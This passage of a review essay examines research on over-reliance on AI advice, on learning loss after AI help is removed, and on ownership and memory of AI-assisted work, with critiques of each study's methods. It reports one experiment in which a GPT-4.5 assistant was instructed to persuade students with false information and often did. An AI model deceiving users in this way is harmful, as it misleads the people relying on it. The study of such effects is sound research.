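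A later set of experiments was designed to rule out sensible deference to AI altogether. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

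In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. A third experiment also recorded accuracy and confidence. Among people who had no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The drop means that some people got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without the AI. These results go further than Shaw and Nave's by showing that AI can change whether people feel able to answer at all.

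Whether it is sensible to defer to an AI depends on what a person has reason to believe, and most people would reasonably expect a chatbot to know more film trivia than they do. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In the researchers' own checks, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly on all but the hardest question, so deferring to one of those models would often have produced right answers.

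### Separating pay from feedback

Study 3 combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. When people could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice, the payments raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in another, and people asked for advice less often. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share rose from 7% to 14%. The payments helped only a little, since all of these figures are far below the 27% to 33% that people got right without AI.

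Feedback had a larger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a GPT-4.5 assistant. The assistant was right on all, half or none of the first four, and on the fifth it always argued against the student's answer. Only some students received the correct answer after each conversation.

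In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure of, and the assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Assistant's first four answers | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident, with feedback | Confident, no feedback |
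|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how easily it persuaded students, whether they had just heard four false answers in a row or four true ones. With feedback, students adjusted a great deal, though 61% of those who were unsure still switched answers after the assistant had made four consecutive mistakes. Feedback therefore probably explains much of the result in Study 3, and users of real products seldom learn so quickly and clearly whether an answer was right.

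The assistant in these experiments had instructions to persuade people, using false information if necessary. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, so the percentages are best read as showing what a model can do when instructed to persuade.

Jones and colleagues also provide the closest test of Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' prediction that a confident human adviser would produce the same results as Shaw and Nave's chatbot. In a fourth experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well than the AI. Whatever the reason for the gap, people often defer to humans too, but having an adviser does not fully explain the chatbot's effect.

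### What the reasons contributed

Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave a rationale, so measuring the rationale's effect would require another condition in which the chatbot gave the same answers without one.

People follow an AI even when it gives them little reasoning to read. Marcoccia and colleagues told their model to answer briefly, yet people who saw its answers almost stopped saying "I don't know". A question about the colour of a uniform also needs little explanation.

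Reasons may matter more when people already have a firm view. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation for some students with one line stating that a wrong answer was correct. Only 17% of these students gave up their confident, correct answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Hearing a case for the wrong answer probably accounts for part of that gap. But the assistant could also respond to objections and press its point in a conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of a reasoning trace, which isn't written to persuade the reader.

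The assistant was only sometimes more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first conversation, about a question students felt sure of, it changed the minds of 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, it did no better when it argued for the truth.

### Long runs of similar tasks

An experiment can also create over-reliance by boring its participants. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, note that studies of AI advice often give people 20 to 50 nearly identical tasks in a row. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's profession with help from a simple statistical model. The model got one biography wrong in every block of five, so the researchers could track over-reliance from block to block.

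People accepted more of the model's mistakes as the session went on. For those who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Some of the extra speed may have come from practice, but practice should not have made people accept more mistakes.

Other participants worked in ten sessions of five tasks each, at least an hour apart. If tiredness was responsible, they should have relied on the model less, but they did not clearly do so. Several complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have reduced fatigue but caused annoyance. Alternatively, people may have come to trust the model after seeing many plausible answers, which would also happen outside a laboratory. The experiment had 47 people in four groups, too few to determine the cause.

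Fatigue is not a good explanation for the results with planted answers. Shaw and Nave set only seven puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues only six questions. The students who talked to a persuasive assistant were often misled in their first conversation about the questions. Even in the 50-task experiment, people accepted nearly half of the model's mistakes at the start. Most of the over-reliance was there from the beginning, though an average over a long session may exaggerate it by several percentage points.

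### Assistants that are usually right

Current models make far fewer mistakes on puzzles like these than Shaw and Nave's chatbot did. If people used an assistant exactly as they did in Study 1, but it was right 98% of the time, they would solve about 70% of the puzzles (0.98 × 71.0 + 0.02 × 31.5), compared with 45.8% alone. The assistant's right answers would raise their score by about 25 percentage points, and its wrong answers would lower it by about 0.3. The assistant would do more harm than good only if the errors it introduced were, on average, more than 80 times as harmful as the ones it prevented.

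A real AI's errors would also differ in kind from planted ones. A strong model is most likely to fail on hard questions, which the user might have got wrong anyway. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions with help from an AI whose mistakes were not planted. One form of help, "top-2 assistance", raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy did not fall, and if anything rose slightly. The study treats this imbalance as a sign of over-reliance, but the help did no measurable harm. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate the harm of relying on AI, and such experiments are common in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that about a third of the studies it covered simulated the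 AI instead of using a real one.

But people may also be less alert to a model that rarely fails. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, unsure students who had seen the assistant get four answers right accepted a false fifth answer 96% of the time, compared with 79.8% in Study 1. Feedback protected students from a bad assistant but seems to have made them more likely to accept a good assistant's mistake. Among students who were confident and correct, 67% of those who had received feedback accepted the assistant's single wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had not.

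The assistant had disagreed with those students twice in the first four questions, and both times the feedback showed that it was right. Deferring when it disagreed a third time was a sensible response to the evidence they had, even though they gave up a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% sure of.

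## Experiments that take the AI away

People who copy every answer from an accurate AI assistant can get a perfect score and learn nothing. To measure learning, researchers have some people work with an AI and others work without one, then test everyone without AI.

People who have used AI could score lower on a later test without it for several reasons. They may have practised less because the AI did steps they would otherwise have done themselves. In that case, scores should be lower even among people who try hard, and the gap should still be there weeks later. They may instead know as much as anyone else but try less hard on the test, which should show up as skipped questions and a gap that shrinks if right answers earn money. Or they may have stopped studying too soon because they believed they understood the material when they didn't. This should matter mostly where people decide for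 themselves how long to study.

Nearly all of these trials compare AI help with none, so they bear on visible reasoning only where participants read worked steps.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After roughly ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

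The second experiment repeated the first with better controls. The third used reading comprehension questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admission test, with five before the assistant disappeared and three after. In both experiments, the control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the test, with worked examples for the fractions and general tips for the reading.

| On the final three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
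|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The 16-point drop in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass by using its answers. Exclusions removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If a quarter of the AI group would also have failed unaided, about 42 people who would have failed stayed in the analysis. In the extreme case where those 42 solved none of the test problems, the other 143 would have averaged about 74%, no worse than the control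 group.

Liu and colleagues point out this flaw, and in the second experiment they screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The drop in that experiment was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5. The drop for reading was 13 points, with a margin of about 9.

The groups in the second experiment still differed in their instructions, which encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and the AI group to use the AI. People who were already working with pen and paper may have done better on the test for that reason alone. The control group in the reading experiment got similar advice about taking their time.

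Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up lowered the scores. But in each experiment, the rise in skipping was only about half as large as the fall in correct answers. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, about half the drop came from problems they attempted and got wrong. Some of those attempts may have been careless, but lack of practice is at least as likely an explanation, especially as one of the three fraction problems on the test exactly repeated a practice problem that the control group had to work out for themselves.

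### People who asked for hints

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who got answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who got hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group's 77% and 7%.

This comparison was not randomised, because people chose how to use the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy problems are a poor measure of ability or motivation. The 37 people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, though neither group had any help from AI. Presumably people who turn down ready-made answers are better at fractions or more conscientious than average. The same may be true of people who ask only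 for hints, in which case they would have done well whatever the assistant gave them.

### Whether people come to expect instant answers

Liu and colleagues propose that AI reduces persistence because people who use it come to expect immediate answers. When an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people expect such tasks to take less time, and working unaided then feels harder than it did before. Liu and colleagues add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they have less reason to keep going.

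The proposal is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Liu and colleagues did not ask how long people expected a problem to take, how hard it felt or whether they thought they could solve it. The higher skip rate among people who asked for answers fits the proposal, but it also fits simpler explanations. People who have not practised three-step fractions find them harder, and skipping hard problems is sensible when the fee is flat. Some may have skipped problems out of annoyance, since losing a useful tool without warning is more annoying than losing a list of reading tips. The AI group may also have inferred that the researchers didn't much mind how they got through the problems.

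Two changes to the experiment would help to separate these accounts. The first is to have the assistant take a minute to produce the same answers. If speed matters, people should give up less often afterwards. The second is to replace the chatbot with a printed answer key. If the key reduced persistence just as much, the cause would be having the answers, and the effect would not be specific to AI.

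Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They warn that it could accumulate over months of daily use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general difficulty of studying such effects: controlled studies can measure whether people acquire skills, but not at the scale of real use, which is recorded only in usage data that don't show whether people are learning.

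### A surprise test 45 days later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui asked 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, however they liked. The others used course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT users averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

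The result points towards weaker learning, because frustration at losing a chatbot can't explain a gap that appears six weeks later. The ChatGPT users may have learned less because they studied less. They reported spending 3.2 hours on the task, while the others reported 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, which suggests that study time accounts for about 40% of it.

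The adjusted gap may be unreliable because it depends on study-time data that Barcaui reports inconsistently. The averages and spreads for study time imply a t-statistic, which compares a difference with its expected random variation, of about 10.8, but the paper reports 4.92. At least one of those numbers must be wrong. Students also estimated their own study hours.

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. But he did not test anyone when they finished studying, and his forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users may instead have learned less and forgotten at the same rate. Each student also researched only one assigned topic, while the questions sampled the whole set of topics, so it is unclear how much of the test covered what each student had researched.

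### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked more closely at what people do while AI is helping them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request, and everyone could search the web. They all then took a quiz without AI.

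Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and many of their errors involved concepts that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by fixing those errors, which is a version of the practice explanation. Typing itself does not seem to have helped, because people who retyped the AI's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

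By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
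| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33%. If their habits caused this difference, people can use AI without learning less as long as they keep asking questions, and those who hand over the work save time mostly by understanding less.

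But the programmers chose how to use the AI, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, and Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link. Some may have turned to the AI to fix their code because they already found the library confusing. The groups are also tiny, with the 86% figure based on two people.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, between 25% and 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and the researchers moved to another platform where they could record screens. Other online trials may have had the same problem. Barcaui did not monitor his control group, and Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI during the test. Hidden AI use during practice would make the harm look smaller than it is, and during a test it could distort the comparison in either direction.

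### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some with no AI.

*Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, and students with a guarded tutor solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot users scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. The tutor users did about as well as those students, so the guardrails removed the harm, but the improvement in practice scores produced no clear gain on the exam.

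Students often asked the plain chatbot for the answer, which suggests they missed out on practice. They may also have learned mistakes. KQED reports that the plain chatbot got the problems right only half the time, and that its step-by-step approach was wrong 42% of the time. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, so the two versions differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed. The trial can't show how much of the harm came from each difference. A current model would make almost no mistakes on high school maths, which should remove most of the harm from bad steps, but students could still be harmed by skipping the work.

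Another trial suggests that holding back answers is not always better. Cao and colleagues (2026), described in a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints first. The first group scored higher on the later test, although the second reported more mental effort. The researchers assigned the type of help at random, so the trial gives better evidence about hints and answers than Liu and colleagues' comparison of self-chosen groups. Giving the answer immediately may have done no harm because it came as feedback on tasks that students were submitting, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants could ask for it before they had tried anything.

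### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

Walker and colleagues searched 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that could credibly show cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and few followed students for long.

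Some of the trials they reviewed found clear gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in a supervised room, with or without ordinary AI tools. Access to AI raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, so the AI seems to have given them more time for the work that helped them on the test.

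The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers. But the main result came from random assignment, and it shows that ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning.

A German experiment with 334 university students also found a gain. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that access to an AI tutor while studying economics raised test performance by 0.23 standard deviations over using a textbook alone. Walker and colleagues report that students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read for ten minutes first.

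Null results are common too. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 6,997 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. An AI tutor that offered hints and explanations slowed the pupils' practice, and they did no better overall on a delayed test. In an earlier trial in a university maths course, AI feedback and a chatbot improved homework but had no significant effect on unaided exams.

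These results conflict less than they seem to, because the control groups were doing different things. The pupils in Türkiye who had no AI solved maths problems, then solved more in the exam. The undergraduates without AI in Contractor and Reyes' trial spent much of their time composing an essay, but their test covered facts and concepts. AI should reduce learning when it replaces the activity being tested, and increase it when it replaces something else. That would also explain why Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging. This is an interpretation of the pattern across trials, though, and none of them was designed to test it.

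### Thinking one has learned

Several of these researchers suspect that AI gives people an inflated sense of what they know. Barcaui calls this "borrowed competence" and presents it as a hypothesis, because he did not ask students how well they thought they had learned. It could explain why the ChatGPT users stopped after 3.2 hours, but they could instead have stopped because they had finished preparing their talks.

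The best evidence of misjudgement that Walker and colleagues review comes from Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), who had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Processing fluency would produce this pattern, since a clear explanation is pleasant to read and note-taking requires effort. But pupils can find a tool helpful without expecting a high score, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

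Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have judged themselves more accurately. Those who used AI correctly reported learning less than those who didn't. Some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They knew that a quiz was coming but had instructions to work as fast as they could, so they may have deliberately traded learning for speed. Misjudgement is an even weaker explanation for Liu and colleagues' results, because participants had a fixed set of problems and couldn't choose to study for longer.

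Researchers could settle much of this simply by asking people to predict their unaided score just before the test. If AI users predict the same score as everyone else and then do worse, they have misjudged their learning. If they predict a lower score and get it, they knew they were learning less by using AI.

### Where people read worked steps

Some participants in these trials did read an AI's explanations. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could analyse, 21 asked for at least one explanation. The three people who always wanted an explanation with their code scored 68%, compared with 39% for the four who took only the code. That is encouraging for visible reasoning, but seven self-selected people are weak evidence. They had also asked for the explanations, and people are more likely to read an explanation they requested than reasoning that appears unprompted.

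*The Impact of Large Language Models on Students* (Blasco and Charisi, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of the steps. The trial involved 122 pupils aged 14 to 18 in Belgium and Spain. In one task, pupils estimated the value of the coins in a jar. A chatbot gave some of them only its estimate and gave the rest an estimate with a step-by-step explanation (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Pupils who saw the steps did significantly better.

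But the pupils made those estimates with the chatbot's answer in front of them. The steps may have taught them how to estimate the contents of a jar, or may only have persuaded them to move their estimates closer to the chatbot's good one. Giving the same pupils a second jar and no chatbot would have shown which had happened.

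## Studies of ownership and memory of AI-assisted work

Testing people without the AI can show what they have learned, but not whether they regard a conclusion as their own. Most research on this sense of ownership concerns writing. Researchers have people write essays, stories or postcards with an AI's help and then ask whose text it is. They have rarely asked the same about a decision that someone reached by following an AI's reasoning.

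Some of the findings about writing should carry over to decisions. Psychologists attribute psychological ownership to controlling a thing and investing time, energy and something of oneself in it, and people can do both with a decision. Someone who accepts an AI's recommendation keeps control, because they could have refused it, but may have invested very little. The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. People may be able to tell from a text's wording who wrote it, while a conclusion such as "fix the mortgage rate" reads the same whoever thought of it. People may therefore forget the source of a conclusion more easily than the source of a paragraph.

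### Essays written with ChatGPT

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Over four months, 54 people wrote essays while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG). For the first three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which participants from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions.

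ChatGPT users reported the least ownership of their essays, and people without tools reported the most. ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting their own essays accurately. EEG connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different sensors are related, was strongest in people without tools, weaker in search users and weakest in ChatGPT users. Former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands when they wrote unaided in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues call this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

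Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism of the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. On the same assumptions, even the less strict, customary target of 80% would require about 100. The only evidence that the effects linger comes from the fourth session, which had 18 people split between two groups.

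The paper's accounts of that session also conflict. In the results section, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion section they quoted them less accurately. Participants were also returning to topics they had written about before, so practice could have affected both their essays and their brain activity.

The EEG results are hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that a "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting them doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. By that count, ChatGPT users had more connections than people without tools in one frequency band. The study's researchers also limited themselves to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how they chose them. Lower connectivity could also reflect a different strategy or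 less motivation. Motivation may well have been low, since The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* notes that nothing important depended on the essays.

The behavioural results matter more than the EEG for the question of detachment. ChatGPT users quoted their essays significantly less accurately than the other two groups, and search users did as well as people without tools. Using an outside source evidently didn't impair memory for the sentences, but having ChatGPT write them probably did. However, people can forget their exact words and still know their argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but didn't report the results.

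The low ownership ratings may simply have been accurate, as Stanković and colleagues suggest. If ChatGPT wrote most of an essay, someone who says the essay isn't really theirs is right.

Two of the original researchers, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), try to correct exaggerated accounts of the study in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. They ask journalists not to write that language models make people "dumber" or "stop thinking", and say they expect studies with other tasks and populations to add to theirs. The FAQ does not address the statistical criticisms. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026) still cited the study as a preprint.

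### Longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership

If people feel they own what they have put effort into, contributing more to AI-assisted work should restore some of that feeling. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested this with short stories. Participants either wrote a story themselves or wrote a prompt from which an AI generated one. The researchers set minimum and maximum lengths for the prompts, which ranged from 3 to 150 words.

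People felt more ownership of a story written with AI when they had written a longer prompt. Their comments suggest that they had thought harder and added plot details. According to *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), this effect levelled off as prompts approached the length of the story.

Few users would accept a compulsory word count, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried making short prompts tedious to submit. Each of 29 people wrote three prompts and submitted the first normally. To submit the other two, they had to hold down a button for up to 60 seconds for one and move a slider up and down as many as 225 times for the other. Longer prompts required less holding or sliding, and a prompt of 150 words required none.

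Both obstacles led to longer prompts and greater ownership. The researchers measured the effects with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no consistent difference between conditions) to 1 (everyone ranks the conditions in the same order). It was 0.29 for prompt length. For ownership, the paper reports 0.13, but its test result implies 9.95 / (29 × 2), or about 0.17, and both values are small.

Even that small effect may have a cause other than the extra words. The median prompt was 35 words with the button and 49 with the slider. At those lengths, people still had to hold the button for about 46 seconds or move the slider about 150 times, and they may have valued the story more because getting it was tedious. Everyone also used the normal button first, so their sense of ownership could have risen as they got used to the task.

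In a second experiment, with 30 people, an AI suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts became longer still, but ownership did not increase. This fits the idea that people need to contribute their own thoughts, not just more words, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Writing tools that try to preserve authorship

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. The 176 participants each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. On a 7-point scale, their sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also found writing with AI about 0.9 points less demanding.

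Each kind of help came with a different kind of text, so part of the drop could reflect how people feel about proposals and cover letters. A comparison within the same tasks avoids this problem. For half of the participants, the editor matched its suggestions to a sample of their own writing. They rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the other participants did, even though the share of AI-suggested text in their documents was about five percentage points higher. A company could therefore raise ownership ratings without getting users to do more thinking.

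Lou and colleagues compared a chatbot with a tool that attached its comments to particular passages of a draft. Writers who used the attached comments made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership, but they also found the tool more mentally demanding. A reasoning trace could similarly attach each step to the fact or figure it concerns, but the study tested feedback on writers' own drafts, not arguments for an AI's answer.

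### The AI ghostwriter effect

People don't always credit an AI for text they think belongs to the AI. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each create four postcards from New York and post them on a website. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one from three AI-written versions, and used one exactly as the AI wrote it.

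Participants then placed each postcard on a scale from "me" to "AI" to show whose text it should be. They placed all three AI-written postcards closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves, and the three did not detectably differ. Choosing or lightly editing a text did not clearly make it feel more like their own, which suggests that having the final say over an AI's conclusion may not make it feel like one's own either. Yet when they filled in the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any given AI-written postcard.

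A second experiment suggests that the form, more than dishonesty, was largely responsible for the failure to credit the AI. In it, 96 people received a ready-made postcard and a menu of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 of them (74%) credited it. Many people in the first experiment may not have realised that they could enter an AI in the author field. A name on a postcard also normally shows who is sending the greetings, regardless of who wrote them. Several participants described the AI as just a tool, while others thought a reader might take offence.

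The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human writer. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI less readily than humans. But their reported test statistic, 31.92, can't be right for these counts, because the test they name can't give a value above 8 when the totals differ by eight people. It is therefore unclear whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

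People who felt that the postcard belonged to the AI were only slightly more likely to name it as an author, with a correlation of 0.24. Whether people put their own name on a text is therefore a poor measure of whether they feel detached from it.

### Remembering the AI's ideas as one's own

People may forget over time which parts of their work came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. Participants thought of half of the ideas themselves and got the other half from a chatbot. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, half of the time with the chatbot's help. About a week later, they saw the sentences again. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to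 write the sentence.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Identified the idea's source correctly | Claimed the idea as their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they identified its source correctly less often than chance. They claimed those ideas as their own about as often as they claimed ideas they had come up with but the AI had put into words. Who wrote the sentence seems to have influenced their judgments about the source as much as who had the idea.

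People also attributed 36% of their own ideas to the AI when the AI had written the sentence, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. On average across the two kinds of sentence, they claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas as their own and attributed about 22% of their own ideas to the AI. They also overestimated how well they had remembered, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues interpret this using the source monitoring framework. According to this theory, people work out where a memory came from by looking for clues in it, such as where they were and what mental work they did. If those clues are weak, they rely on how familiar or fluent the material feels. Putting an idea into words takes mental work, and a week later someone may mistake the memory of that work for a memory of having the idea.

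The experiment made confusion especially likely. Participants produced 40 ideas of a few words each in about 75 minutes, switching between working alone and using the chatbot. The follow-up also showed them the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who consults an AI once about an important decision should remember it better. But over months of daily use, a person might consult an AI about hundreds of small matters, which is closer to what the participants did.

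Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* argues that people often mistake the internet's knowledge for their own but see a chatbot as an oracle, separate from themselves. That may be true during the conversation, but the memory results suggest that this sense of separation fades once people have reworked the chatbot's answers.

### How the two errors fit together

A person can feel little ownership of a text and still overrate their part in the result, because the two judgements concern different things and use different evidence. Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot for a strategy paper and sends it to a client with few changes. If asked that afternoon whose text it is, she remembers pasting it and says it is the AI's. But she may also think the paper is good because she asked the right question and recognised a good answer. Both opinions could be sincere, and the second could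 be partly correct.

Over the following week, she explains the paper's main idea to several colleagues in her own words. She remembers working on the idea in those conversations, while her memory of the exchange with the chatbot fades. She may then believe that the idea was hers, while still saying that she didn't write the paper. A similar confusion about competence may have contributed to the overestimated scores of people who solved problems with a chatbot, but the researchers in that experiment did not ask them how much of the success they credited to themselves.

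This account combines results from different people doing different tasks. To test it, researchers would need to ask people about the ownership of a text on the day they produced it, then ask the same people some weeks later where its ideas came from.

### Four kinds of ownership in one decision

Suppose a manager has to choose between two applicants to lead a project. An AI recommends the less experienced one, arguing that he has already rescued a failing project. The manager finds this convincing, puts the argument into her own words in an email to her colleagues, and offers him the job.

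She may feel that the decision is hers because she could have rejected the advice. But if a colleague asks why one rescue should outweigh ten more years of experience, she may have no answer beyond the AI's original point. A month later, she may have forgotten that the point came from the AI. If the new project leader does badly, she may accept responsibility or say she only followed the system's recommendation.

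A person can defend a decision without correctly remembering where the argument for it came from, feeling attached to it, or accepting blame for it, and none of these guarantees the others. A manager could defend a hiring decision well while wrongly remembering the AI's argument as her own. Another could remember exactly what the AI contributed and feel no attachment to the decision, but still accept the blame because hiring is her job.

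| | How to test it | Closest existing measurement |
|---|---|---|
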